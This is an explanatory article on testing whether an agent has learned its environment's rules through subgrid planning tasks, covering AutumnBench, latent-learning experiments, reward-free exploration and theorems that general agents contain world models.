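# Planning to a target subgrid state as a test of whether an agent has learned how its world works

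## What is a world model, and how can one be tested?

In artificial intelligence, a world model is whatever an agent has learned that lets it predict how its actions will change its surroundings. The agent can be a computer program, a robot, an animal or a person. In one test for a world model, the agent explores a small grid of coloured cells without knowing the rules that govern them. It then sees a target pattern for part of the grid and has to act until that part matches. The agent scores 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Researchers treat the score as evidence of how well the agent has learned the rules, but the score also depends on other abilities.

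### An agent and its environment

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of someone who cooks regularly in their own kitchen. The cook is the agent, and the kitchen is the *environment* the agent acts in. Its *state* is how things stand at a given moment, such as where the knives are, how hot the burner is and how far along the stew is. The cook never sees all of this. An *observation* is the part that reaches the agent, such as the steam escaping from a covered pot. Turning a knob is an *action*. The *dynamics*, or transition function, are the rules that determine which state follows, or how probable each possible next state is, when the agent takes an action in a given state. The cook's world model is what they have learned of those rules, and it lets them judge from the steam when the stew will be done.

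A *policy* is a rule that determines the agent's next action from what it has seen and its goal, if it has one. For example, "Turn the heat down when the lid rattles" could be part of the cook's policy. A *planner* is a procedure that uses a world model to search for a sequence of actions expected to reach a goal. The cook is planning when they work out which of four dishes to start first.

Suppose a toy grid has five rows and five columns and starts empty. Clicking on a column releases a coloured drop, which lands on the lowest free cell in that column. Clicking on a full column does nothing. Pressing the up arrow switches the next drop from red to blue or back, but the screen doesn't show which colour is loaded. The goal is a red cell in the bottom left corner with a blue cell to its right, and the other 23 cells may hold anything. An agent that knows the rules but not the loaded colour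 can click on the fifth column first to see which colour comes out, then reach the goal in three or four more actions.

This little world has nearly two billion states. Nobody could learn it by memorising them, but the rules fit in three sentences.

The dynamics are usually written as a function T : S × A → Δ(S), where S is the set of states, A the set of actions, and Δ(S) the set of probability distributions over states. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) writes a policy as π(a | h, g), the probability of choosing action a given the task g and the history h of observations and actions so far. The history matters whenever part of the state is hidden. In the toy grid, the agent can only know the loaded colour by remembering the last drop and counting how many times it has pressed the arrow since. Researchers call a setting with hidden state a partially observable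 Markov decision process (POMDP).

An agent can work without an explicit world model. Zhu distinguishes model-based from model-free methods in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards. Model-based methods learn to predict the environment and use the predictions to plan or to improve a policy. Model-free methods learn directly from experience which actions bring rewards.

Researchers use the term "world model" in different ways. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) gives the core meaning as predicting the next state from the current state and an action. It also notes that a vision researcher may judge a world model by how good its generated frames look, while a reinforcement learning practitioner asks whether it improves task performance. Two papers can therefore both report strong progress without being comparable. The narrower, core meaning suits a planning test. *A Definition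 and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) argues that a useful world model has to predict how the environment changes when the agent intervenes, which takes more than predicting pixels.

Grid worlds suit these tests better than kitchens, mainly because a designer can write their rules exactly, which gives a right answer to compare with the agent's. The rules can also be new. People already know about fire, and a language model's training data includes cookbooks, but the drop-and-switch world above is unfamiliar to both. The same grid can also be given to a program as text and to a person in a browser, which is one reason Warrier and colleagues chose Autumn, a small programming language for grid worlds. However, grids are less realistic, so skill with coloured cells may not carry over to cooking.

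### Predict, look inside, or set a goal

The most direct test is to hide some or all of the next frame and have the agent predict it. This needs no planner and is easy to score, but it is hard to decide which errors should count. A click in the toy grid changes at most one of the 25 cells, so an agent that always predicts no change gets at least 96% of the cells right without having learned anything about how the grid works.

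A model can predict individual steps well and still behave oddly over longer stretches. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa and colleagues trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind language models, to predict the next turn in taxi rides through Manhattan. The street map they reconstructed from the generated routes contained streets with physically impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets. They also introduced errors into real routes at the rate a model made them, to show that a few random errors would not explain the flaws in the map.

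*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) describes how researchers examined the inside of a network of this kind and found a faithful street map, which the network uses to navigate. A separate mechanism, which they call a compass, steers it toward the destination. When they disabled the compass, the network still made legal moves but became much worse at reaching distant destinations. So a tangled set of routes can come from a bad map or from bad use of a good one, and we can't tell which from the routes alone.

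The second kind of test looks inside the network. The standard tool is a *probe*, which *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) describes as a simple function that researchers train on a network's internal activity to see whether it can recover some fact about the environment. The best-known example is a network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts how probes recovered the full board from the network's activity, though the network had never seen a board or the rules. The first probes were complex enough that they might have computed the board themselves. Later work found that simple linear probes were enough, provided they coded squares as "mine" or "yours" rather than black or white. Even more convincingly, when researchers edited the internal board, the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited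 board.

The argument depends on the editing, because a network may encode a fact without using it. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026), the probe's board matched the true position better than the network's moves did, which suggests that the moves depended only weakly on what the probe was reading. By contrast, *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) reports interventions showing that learned simulators of the video games Breakout and Pong do use the game state that probes find. The method requires access to the network's internals and a good idea of what to look for, so it can't be used to test a person at a browser or a commercial AI system whose owner keeps the network private.

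The remaining option is to give the agent a goal and see what it can bring about. This works on anything that can act, whatever form its knowledge takes, and it tests the knowledge in use. A theorem about agents that can reach many different goals makes precise the link between reaching goals and having a world model. But the results are hard to interpret. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026) treats performance on the final task as the most faithful measure of a model's usefulness, but concedes that it reveals little about why a particular failure happened. The agent may have had the wrong rules, or the right rules and a poor planner. Success is also ambiguous, especially when the agent has practised the task.

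### What a high score on a practised task can hide

Suppose an agent plays the toy grid ten thousand times, always with the same goal and with red loaded at the start. It can score 1 every time with a memorised policy of "click one, press up, click two". If blue is loaded instead, this policy produces the wrong pattern, and if the goal changes to two reds, the agent doesn't know what to do. An agent with a world model can work out a new plan in both cases, but the two agents would be indistinguishable on the practised task.

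Something similar happened with Atari games. The Arcade Learning Environment, a standard collection of them for comparing learning programs, was originally fully deterministic, so the same actions from the same start always led to the same outcome. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) describes an algorithm called the Brute, built to exploit that. It keeps a tree of the histories it has been through and follows the best one so far, occasionally taking a random action to look for a better one. On Asterix it averaged 6,909 points, against 3,501 for DQN, a well-known neural network agent, though it did very badly at other games, such as Freeway. The researchers then introduced "sticky actions", which give the game a 0.25 probability at each step of repeating the previous action and ignoring the new one. The Brute's average on Asterix fell to 308, while DQN's fell only to 3,123.

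So DQN was responding to the screen rather than repeating a fixed sequence of moves, but that doesn't show that it understood the games. In Pong, the computer opponent moves its paddle up and down to follow the ball, so an agent can locate the ball by watching the opponent. Earlier work had found agents doing this. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) looks for such shortcuts by altering Atari games, mostly to make them easier. In one altered version of Pong, the opponent stays still while the ball travels toward the agent. In one altered version of Freeway, a game about getting a chicken across a road, the cars are stopped.

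People who had practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes did better on the altered version in 13 of 15 games. IMPALA, the most robust of the neural network agents that learned directly from the screen, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15, and the others did worse. A drop doesn't prove that an agent was ignorant of the original rules, since even a perfect model of ordinary Pong is wrong about a lazy opponent. But an agent that had learned how the ball moves would hardly need to rely on the opponent's behaviour, and one that had learned how cars affect chickens should have no trouble when the cars are stopped.

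### Exploring first, with the goal to come later

One way to detect a memorised policy is to alter the game. Another, which psychologists used before AI researchers did, is to withhold the goal until the agent has finished exploring, so that it cannot practise reaching it.

In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran three groups of hungry rats through a maze daily. One group found food at the end from the first day, another never found any, and the third found food only from day 11. Ormrod (2008), in *Studying Cognitive Phenomena with Behaviorist Techniques*, explains that if learning required reward, the third group should have started improving on day 11, at the pace of beginners. Instead, once the food appeared, these rats caught up with the first group and then made fewer wrong turns than it did. They had apparently been learning the maze during the ten days without food, but had no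 reason to show it. Tolman called this *latent learning*, and he came to think that rats build a "cognitive map" of their surroundings.

The experiment proves less than textbooks tend to claim. Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, reviewed 48 introductory psychology books and listed two common claims among their errors: that the results show unequivocally that reward is unnecessary for learning, and that only a cognitive map can explain them. Getting out of the maze was itself a small reward, as *Tell me why*, an article on episodic memory, points out. The meta-analysis *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* found that Tolman's 1946 experiment, in which rats appeared to choose a shortcut they had never taken, replicates poorly and offers little evidence of shortcutting.

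A more specific rival to the map is the *successor representation*. Menezes, Zeng and Cheng (2026), in *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*, simulated latent learning with agents that learn this representation, in a 10-by-10 grid and in a copy of Tolman's maze. For each state s and action a, the agent learns M(s, s′, a), the expected number of later visits to each state s′, with visits further in the future counting for less. When a reward R appears, the agent values each action by adding up M(s, s′, a) × R(s′) over all states s′, and takes the action with the highest value. After 50 unrewarded trials, these agents learned to reach the reward faster than agents that had not explored, much as the rats did.

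A successor representation can serve a new goal, so it is more than a memorised route, but it does not amount to a grasp of the dynamics because its visit counts depend on how the agent behaved while exploring. Menezes and colleagues found that exploration helped more when it had ended at the future reward site than when the agent had wandered freely, and Karn and Munn had seen the same in rats. Withholding the goal therefore rules out rehearsal of that goal but does not show what the agent learned instead.

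Computer scientists came to the same arrangement from two directions. One began with wanting a single agent that could pursue many goals. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) traces this idea to work by Leslie Kaelbling in 1993. By 2015 researchers had a single network that took both the state and the goal as inputs. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) treats each goal g as a yes-or-no condition on states, f(s) = 1 or 0, that need not specify every property of the state. A goal that requires red in the corner and blue beside it, but leaves the other 23 cells free, is of this kind. However, agents trained this way still practise reaching goals.

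The other direction is to give the agent no practice with the reward it will be tested on. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) splits the problem into two phases. In the first, the agent explores without a reward, using an algorithm that ensures it visits every state it has a reasonable chance of reaching, and estimates the transition probabilities from the data. In the second, it receives a reward function, which an adversary may have chosen, and must plan from its estimates without acting in the environment again. The paper proves that one round of exploration can be enough for any number of rewards.

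This generality requires more episodes. With S states, A actions, H steps per episode and a permitted shortfall of ε from the best possible reward, an agent that knows the reward in advance needs on the order of S·A·H²/ε² episodes. An agent that doesn't know the reward needs at least on the order of S²·A·H²/ε² in the worst case, which is S times as many. For the toy grid, S is nearly two billion. But that increase applies to an agent that treats every state as unrelated to every other. An agent that has worked out how the drops fall doesn't need to test them in each of two billion arrangements. AutumnBench, a set of grid-world tests by Warrier and colleagues, relies on this. Its worlds run on compact programs, and an agent that works out the rules can plan through states it has never visited.

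## How does a subgrid planning task work?

WorldTest is Warrier and colleagues' general procedure for testing world models. They carry it out on AutumnBench, which has 43 grid worlds. Each world has one subgrid planning task, in which the agent explores and then has to match a target pattern. The steps are easiest to follow in a smaller, invented world.

### A world with a switch and a door

The grid has five columns and five rows, and (x, y) stands for the cell in column x and row y, counting from 0 at the top left. A red block starts at (0,0). Each arrow key moves it one cell, unless a wall or the edge of the grid is in the way. Column 2 is a grey wall with a door at (2,2). Clicking (0,4) toggles the door between open and closed, but does nothing while the block is in the doorway. Clicking anywhere else does nothing.

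```
        x
      0 1 2 3 4
y  0  B . # . .
   1  . . # . .
   2  . . D . .
   3  . . # . .
   4  S . # . .
```

B is the block, # the wall, D the door and S the switch. The agent sees only colours. The closed door is grey like the wall, while the open door and the switch are black like the empty cells. So the agent can't see that there is a door until it clicks on the bottom left corner.

One goal in this world, Goal A, is to have the block at (1,1) in the top-left 2×2 subgrid, with that subgrid's other three cells black. Pressing right and then down is enough. Goal B is to have the block at (4,4) in the bottom-right 2×2 subgrid, again with the other three cells black. This takes at least nine actions: one click on (0,4) and eight moves, for example down twice, right four times and down twice.

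An agent that knows what two of the arrow keys do can reach Goal A and score 1, even if it has never found the switch or believes that the right half of the grid is out of reach. Only Goal B tests whether the agent knows about the switch, because an agent can't reach B without clicking on (0,4). B still leaves some rules untested, since an agent could reach it without knowing that the left and up arrows work or that a second click closes the door.

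Warrier and colleagues describe the test phase as a challenge that only an agent with a correct world model can solve. Whether that is true depends heavily on the goal. AutumnBench has one planning goal per world, so if it included this world with Goal A, the planning score would be no evidence of whether the agent understood the switch.

### From exploration to score

In WorldTest, the testers first tell the agent what type of task to expect. Before a planning task, they tell it that it will have to reach target colours in part of the grid and will score only if it succeeds. They don't tell it which cells or colours. People get this information from an interactive tutorial, and language models get it from a written description in their prompt.

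In the interaction phase that follows, the agent can press keys, click or wait, and it can reset the world to its initial state any number of times. There is no time limit, and its actions don't directly affect the score. In the door world, a thorough agent might click on every cell, notice (2,2) turn black, and then move the block through to see what is on the other side, while a less curious agent might push the block around the left half and decide that it has seen everything.

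The agent decides when to leave the interaction phase and take the test. An agent that explores forever gets no score, so it has to judge when it knows enough. The testers reveal the goal only after the agent has made that choice. An agent that missed the switch and is then given Goal B can't go back to the interaction phase.

The agent can, however, keep learning. It uses its world model to form a policy that can take every new observation into account. It can therefore act in *closed loop*, choosing each action after seeing the result of the last one. It could instead act in *open loop*, carrying out a fixed plan without looking at the results. Either works in the door world, where nothing is random, as long as the plan is right.

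The agent can no longer reset during the test phase. This hardly matters in the door world, because the agent can undo every move and click, but in a world where objects disappear permanently, one careless action can make the goal unreachable. The testers then score the result.

Warrier and colleagues write the whole procedure as a function τ that takes the explored world M and a task parameter ξ:

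τ(M, ξ) = (M′, R, H)

M′ is the challenge world, R is the scoring rule and H is the number of steps the agent takes. In a planning task, ξ is the goal, M′ is the same world without the reset action, and R gives a score of 1 or 0. Other choices of τ produce other types of task, including ones where M′ has different rules from M.

People and language models go through the same steps under somewhat different conditions. People use a browser, where the grid updates three to eight times a second, depending on the world, and doing nothing counts as waiting. Models have no time limit on each step, and they receive the full history of their interaction each time.

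### What counts as reaching the goal

Warrier and colleagues define a planning goal as a pair (S, g). S is the set of cells in the subgrid (the letter no longer stands for the set of states), and g gives a target colour for each of those cells. Goals A and B have the same g and differ only in S:

S for Goal A = {(0,0), (1,0), (0,1), (1,1)}

S for Goal B = {(3,3), (4,3), (3,4), (4,4)}

g = (black, black, black, red)

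The agent succeeds when its final observation o_T satisfies o_T|_S = g, meaning that it sees the target colours in the cells of S. The other 21 cells can have any colour.

Several full states can therefore satisfy one goal. The door world has 41 states, 20 with the door closed and 21 with it open, because an open door gives the block one more cell to occupy. Two of these states satisfy Goal A, because the block must be at (1,1) but the door can be open or closed. Goal B also has two satisfying states, since the agent can close the door again once the block is through. The agent can reach Goal B with any of 36 nine-action plans, because the block can take any of nine shortest routes and the agent can click at any of four points before the block enters the doorway.

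The formula refers to the final observation, but according to the prompt for language models, the testers check the grid at every timestep, so a momentary match is apparently enough. In the door world this makes no difference, because the block stays where the agent leaves it. But 25 of AutumnBench's 43 worlds visibly change even when the agent does nothing, so a pattern there could match at one timestep and break up at the next.

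People see the goal as a second, static grid next to the one they are acting on, with everything outside the subgrid shaded out. Language models get text. The current grid is a list of rows, each of which is a list of colour names, and the target has the same format. A mask of the same size has a 1 for each cell that counts and a 0 for each cell to ignore. The mask for Goal B has a 1 for each of the four cells in the bottom-right 2×2 subgrid and a 0 for each of the other 21.

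The models receive the target again at every step of the test phase. They are also told that they can't reset, should plan carefully, and may quit if they are stuck. On AutumnBench's largest grids, the current grid, the target and the mask have 625 entries each, and the models have to match these entries correctly to find what is still missing.

### The worlds of AutumnBench

AutumnBench's grids range from 3×3 to 25×25, and most are 16×16. Each world has at most about five types of object and between 1 and 12 colours. Some worlds resemble Atari games or board and puzzle games such as Nim, while others imitate physical processes such as plant growth, buoyancy or sandcastle building. In 11 of them, fixed cells act as buttons, much like the switch at (0,4). The actions in every world are the four arrow keys, a click on any cell, and a "no-op", which lets one timestep pass. Seventeen of the worlds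 are stochastic, so the same action in the same state can have different results.

Most of the Autumn programs behind these worlds are under 40 lines long. *Combining Functional and Automata Synthesis to Discover Causal Reactive Programs* (Das, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2023) introduced the language and an algorithm that tries to reconstruct a world's program from a recording of someone playing in it. The algorithm doesn't require any goals. Autumn games often have no way to win, as the research institute Basis explained in *Autumn* (2023), because the point is to work out how everything in them works. WorldTest adds the goals afterwards.

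An Autumn program has four parts. The first sets the size of the grid and its background colour. The second defines the types of object, with their shapes and colours. The third lists the individual objects and how they behave when nothing interferes with them, such as a block that falls one cell per timestep until it hits something. The fourth consists of "on" clauses, each of which makes a specified change whenever its condition holds.

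The switch in the door world would need only one such clause, which toggles the door on a click at (0,4) if the block is not in the doorway. A clause has a condition p(s, a) on the state s and the action a, and a change i. Whenever p(s, a) is true, the next state is i(s). The program runs its clauses in order, and a later one can add to or override what an earlier one did. The clauses and the objects' default behaviour together make up the transition function that the agent is trying to learn.

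The agent sees only the colour of the topmost object in each cell. Everything else the program tracks is hidden, and all but a few of AutumnBench's worlds have at least one hidden variable. Das and colleagues give an example based on the video game Mario. Mario is a red cell that moves around and collects gold coins. A click fires a bullet upward and uses up one coin, but does nothing if Mario has no coins. The number of coins doesn't appear on the grid, so a click can fire a bullet in one situation and do nothing in another that looks the same. To predict what a click will do, an agent has to work out that there is a count and keep it in memory.

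A subgrid goal consists of colours, so it can't directly specify a hidden variable, such as having two coins in the Mario world. But reaching a goal can still depend on the coins. If the target is a bullet in a certain cell, the agent first has to collect a coin, although neither the grid nor the goal shows how many coins it has. Goal B is similar in that the agent has to click on a cell well outside the target subgrid.

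An agent that knows all the rules may still be unable to plan its whole route in advance. Warrier and colleagues describe a 5×5 treasure hunt in which the agent moves a grey probe, and a blue bar along the top shows a noisy estimate of the distance to the nearest treasure. Clicking on a hidden treasure turns it gold. The program places the treasures at random, so even an agent that had read the program would have to search for them.

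### Two other tasks in the same worlds

Besides its planning task, each AutumnBench world has a masked-frame prediction task and a change detection task, for 129 tasks in total. The other two tasks could also use the door world.

In masked-frame prediction, the agent watches a recording instead of acting in the world. It sees a sequence of actions and the grid after each one, but part of the grid is blank toward the end, and the agent must choose which of six patterns belongs in the blank part of the last frame. Exactly one is right, even in stochastic worlds, so a random guess is right one time in six. In the door world, the testers could show a click on (0,4), blank out the whole grid, and then list the eight moves from the plan for Goal B. An agent that knew about the switch would choose the pattern with the block at (4,4), while one that didn't would expect the block to get stuck against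 the wall and end up at (1,4). This tests the same rule as Goal B without requiring the agent to come up with the plan.

In change detection, the agent acts in a world where one rule changes at some point, and it has to identify when. For example, the switch might stop working at the third click. The correct answer, t\*, is the first timestep at which the agent's observations become impossible under the original rules, so an unlikely event in a stochastic world doesn't count. An answer of t\* or one step earlier scores 1, and anything before that scores 0. Unlike planning, change detection gives partial credit for late answers. A later answer t scores 1.377 / (1 − x·e^(−x)) − 1.178, where x = t/t\*. An answer of twice the correct time scores about 0.71, and no late answer scores below about 0.2.

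### When the goal is hidden too

In an AutumnBench planning task, the agent is given its goal at the start of the test phase. In some other tests, it has to discover the goal itself. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes such an environment with two unknown functions, a transition function T and a completion predicate G, where G(s) = 1 if the task is complete in state s and 0 if it isn't. The goal in a subgrid planning task reveals G, since G(s) = 1 exactly when the cells in S have the colours in g. The agent therefore only has to learn T.

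ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation describes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), is a prominent test with a hidden G. It consists of 135 small games from the foundation. The player sees a 64×64 grid with up to 16 colours, and nothing changes between turns. The player can use some subset of five keys, an undo action and a click on a cell. The instructions for language models begin "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", without explaining what winning involves.

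Each game has at least six levels, and a level ends when the player meets its win condition. The first level is deliberately easy, so a player can win by accident and start to work out why. In one game that Zeng and colleagues discuss, the player carries a symbol and must transform it to match a target before running out of energy. Players have to discover what the symbol is for and how to change it.

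Exploration also lowers an agent's score in ARC-AGI-3. If a capable first-time human player needs h actions to complete a level and the agent needs a, the agent's score for the level is (h/a)², capped slightly above 1. An agent that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 scores 1%. In AutumnBench, by contrast, an agent can click on every cell a hundred times before the test without lowering its score.

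Zeng and colleagues also use DiG-bench, a set of text games whose rules and win conditions are hidden. In one game, the player tests strings of characters to see which satisfy a hidden rule, then classifies new strings and loses a life for each mistake.

The ARC Prize Foundation hides the goal to measure whether an agent can set its own goals as well as explore, model and plan. This makes the test broader but failures harder to interpret. An agent may understand perfectly how the pieces move and still fail because it is aiming for the wrong arrangement. Showing the agent the goal rules out that explanation, so it is the better choice for testing whether the agent has learned the dynamics.

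In March 2026, leading AI systems scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. By November, ARC Prize listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%. Better models account for only part of the gain, because the software around a model also affects how much it can remember. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the same model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it saved, and 99.9%, at a lower effort setting, when the software preserved its reasoning between requests.

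## Why would reaching a goal show that an agent knows the rules?

An agent in AutumnBench can't practise for its goal. If it reaches the goal, and not by luck, it must have learned something while exploring that also applies to a goal it had never seen. This is most likely knowledge of the environment's dynamics. Warrier and colleagues treat each goal as a question about the environment as a whole. In the door world, for example, an agent can answer the question "Can the block get into the bottom right corner?" by moving it there.

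The argument has a gap, because an agent can reach a goal it never practised for by repeating actions it has recorded. Suppose an agent wanders around the door world for an hour and lists every state it has been in, along with the actions that took it there from the start. If Goal B is on the list and the test begins from the same position, the agent can look up those actions and repeat them. It doesn't need to understand the switch to do this.

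However, a complete list, with a route to each of the 41 states, would contain a lot of information about the rules. A reader would notice that the block never gets past column 2 without a click on (0,4). So perhaps an agent that can reach enough different goals has to contain a model of its world in some form.

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem that supposedly shows that anything good at controlling a system must be a model of that system, but a policy that takes the same action in every state can satisfy the theorem. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent behaviour doesn't need internal models, because an agent can consult the world itself. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proved that an agent that copes with a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model. A 2025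 theorem keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal, which is closer to a planning test.

### Agents, goals and failure rates

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved that if an agent is good enough at a wide enough range of goals, its policy encodes a model of its environment. The proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that its rules don't change, that the agent sees the whole state, and that it can get from any state to any other. The door world meets all of these conditions. In the proof, an agent is a deterministic policy that takes a goal and the history so far and returns one action. A world model is a set of estimates P̂ of the true transition probabilities P, with a limit on how far off any estimate can be.

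The simplest goals consist of a set of acceptable states (or states and actions) and a time, which can be now, the next step, or eventually. Richens and colleagues combine these goals in two ways. A *sequential* goal is a list of sub-goals that the agent must meet in order, such as opening the door, then taking the block to (4,4), then closing the door. A *composite* goal joins sequential goals with "or". Their example is a robot that must either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The *depth* of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence, so the door goal has depth 3.

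The agent doesn't have to be perfect. Its *failure rate* δ measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent:

P(agent reaches the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent reaches the goal)

If the best possible agent would reach a goal 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.25 reaches it at least 60% of the time. The theorem assumes that the agent meets this relative bound for every composite goal up to some depth n, although the proof uses only a small subset of those goals.

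Theorem 1 states that for n greater than 1, the agent's policy determines an estimate of every transition probability, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an outcome with P = 0.5 and an agent with n = 51 and δ = 0, the limit on the error is √(0.5/50) = 0.1. If the agent is only half as good as the best possible one (δ = 0.5), the limit rises to about 0.14. The limit falls if the agent is competent at deeper goals. Even an agent with δ = 0.99 must have P right to within 0.1 if it maintains that performance on goals up to a depth of 5,001.

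The theorem requires much less of an agent for rare events. At n = 51 and δ = 0, the error limit for an outcome that happens 1% of the time is about 2 percentage points, so the agent can behave as if that outcome never happens.

### How a choice can reveal a probability

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose the switch in the door world is worn, so that a click on it works only with probability P. The block is at (0,0), where pressing left or up does nothing, and the door is closed. The agent will click the switch 25 times with the door closed, closing the door again whenever it opens. It has to achieve one of two things:

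- press left first, and then have the door open on at most k of the 25 tries;
- press up first, and then have the door open on more than k of the 25 tries.

This is a composite goal of depth 51, with one sub-goal for the first key press and two for each try. After the first key press, the agent has almost nothing left to decide because it can't influence whether a click works, so that key press is a bet on how reliable the switch is.

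The tester repeats the request for this first key press, raising k each time. "More than k" is the better bet when k is low, and "at most k" is better when k is high. A perfect agent changes its bet around the median number of openings, which is close to 25 × P. The tester can therefore estimate P from the k at which the agent changes its bet, without looking inside the agent or at the switch.

The table shows the odds when P = 0.5, and which bets an agent can make without exceeding its failure rate.

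| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Allowed bets if δ = 0 | Allowed bets if δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.79 | more than k | more than k |
| 11 | 0.35 | 0.65 | more than k | either |
| 12 | 0.50 | 0.50 | either | either |
| 13 | 0.65 | 0.35 | at most k | either |
| 14 | 0.79 | 0.21 | at most k | at most k |

A perfect agent first bets on "at most k" when k is 12 or 13. Dividing by 25 gives an estimate of 0.48 or 0.52. The agent with δ = 0.5 may first make this bet at any k from 11 to 14, so its estimate is between 0.44 and 0.56. Both agents give more accurate estimates than the theorem guarantees, because the guarantee must hold for every value of P, n and δ.

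The general formula comes from the same reasoning. Let N be the number of tries and k\* the value at which the agent changes over. The agent was still betting on "more than k" at k = k\* − 1, so the chance of at least k\* openings must be at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ). If k\* is t standard deviations above the mean, the one-sided Chebyshev inequality limits that chance to 1/(1 + t²), so t² ≤ 1/(1 − δ). A similar argument covers values below the mean. The standard deviation is √(NP(1 − P)), so k\*/N is within √(P(1 − P)/(N(1 − δ))) of P. Since N tries make a goal of depth n = 2N + 1, replacing N with (n − 1)/2 gives Theorem 1.

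If P is 0 or 1, the error limit is zero. An agent with any failure rate below 1 can never choose a bet that is certain to lose, so its choices reveal exactly what the switch does. This matters for AutumnBench because 26 of its 43 worlds are deterministic. If the tester knows that a world is deterministic, a single try shows whether a given action in a given state leads to a given result.

The tester still needs a separate series of bets for each combination of state, action and next state. The door world has 41 states and 30 actions (four arrow keys, 25 clickable cells, and waiting), which makes about 50,000 combinations. With 25 values of k for each, the full procedure requires over a million goals, although Richens and colleagues note that a binary search would need far fewer values of k.

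### Recovering a model from an imperfect agent

The weak point of Theorem 1 is that its bound on the failure rate, δ, has to hold for every goal the proof uses. A realistic agent might do very well on most goals but always fail at a few. Then δ = 1 and the theorem guarantees nothing. Richens and colleagues therefore ran an experiment to see whether the method still works for such agents.

The researchers generated random environments with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. They trained each agent on a record of 500 to 10,000 random actions, with ten agents for each length. They then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices alone, using a simpler set of bets than the one in the proof.

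Every agent failed completely on some goals, but the estimates were still good. With bets of depth 50, the average error was 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps and 0.034 for those trained on 10,000. The error also fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as in Theorem 1, except that n here is the greatest depth at which an agent's average failure rate was 0.04 or less.

Deeper bets reduced the error more for agents with more training. Going from depth 10 to depth 600 cut the average error from 0.066 to 0.031 for agents trained on 10,000 steps. For those trained on 500 steps, it fell only from 0.171 to 0.155, presumably because their model of the environment was poor.

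Each of these agents built an explicit model from its training data and used it to choose its bets. The experiment therefore shows that an outsider can recover an agent's model from its choices when it has one. It isn't evidence for the theorem's more surprising claim, that agents without an explicit model have a hidden one.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) later proved that a good average can be enough. The proof limits only the agent's average failure rate over all the bets, and lets the agent randomise. Choosing the worse of two bets lowers the agent's success rate in proportion to how much worse that bet is. In the row for k = 10 above, the worse bet has a 0.21 chance of success and the better one 0.79, so an agent that falls 5% short of the best possible result there can choose the worse bet at most about 7% of the time. The agent can choose at random when the two bets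 are nearly equal, but this happens for only a few values of k, so it does little harm to the estimate.

### Agents that randomise or can't see everything

Randomising lets an agent hide some of what it knows, or get by with knowing less. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the 2025 theorem to agents that randomise, but only for δ below 0.5 and with a looser error limit. For P = 0.5, δ = 0 and 25 tries, the limit is about 0.18 instead of 0.1. The extension stops at 0.5 because an agent that tosses a coin for every bet succeeds half the time, which is always at least half as good as the best possible agent, and its choices reveal nothing.

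Cifuentes also showed that simpler composite goals, with only two sequences joined by "or", are enough. By comparison, the goal "at most 12 openings in 25 tries" joins nearly 17 million sequences, one for each order of openings and failures that satisfies it. With two sequences, the agent might have to choose between having the door open three times in a row and having it fail to open five times in a row. The chances of these outcomes are P³ and (1 − P)⁵, so the agent's choice shows which is larger, and different numbers of repetitions narrow P down further. For deterministic agents with δ below 0.5, the error shrinks in proportion to log n / n, which is faster than 1/√n.

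The second half of his extension covers environments where the agent sees only part of the state. Surprisingly, it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the bets require very little skill. After its first choice, the agent can act at random, since there is no time limit and random actions will eventually bring it back to the right state for another try. The agent only has to know which bet is more likely to succeed, and it may win without ever finding out that it has.

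This works because the goals refer to the true state. Cifuentes points out that if they referred to what the agent observes, an optimal agent might not need to know the dynamics at all. In a world where everything looks the same, for instance, all policies are equally good at producing a given observation. Subgrid goals refer to observations, since they specify the colours the agent should see, so Cifuentes's extension doesn't cover them. Theorem 1 doesn't apply to most AutumnBench worlds either, because all but a few have hidden variables.

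Nayebi's results on partly hidden worlds fit better because they concern bets about future observations. In the Mario example, an agent that reliably wins bets on whether a click will fire a bullet must distinguish in memory between histories that leave Mario with a coin and those that don't. Nayebi proved that an agent with a low average failure rate on such bets must remember the distinctions the bets test, but not necessarily any others.

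### What this means for a single subgrid goal

An AutumnBench planning goal has the form "eventually make these cells match these colours". A goal's depth, n, is its number of sub-goals, so Goal B has depth 1 even though it takes at least nine actions. Theorem 1 provides no useful limit at this depth, because its denominator is zero when n = 1.

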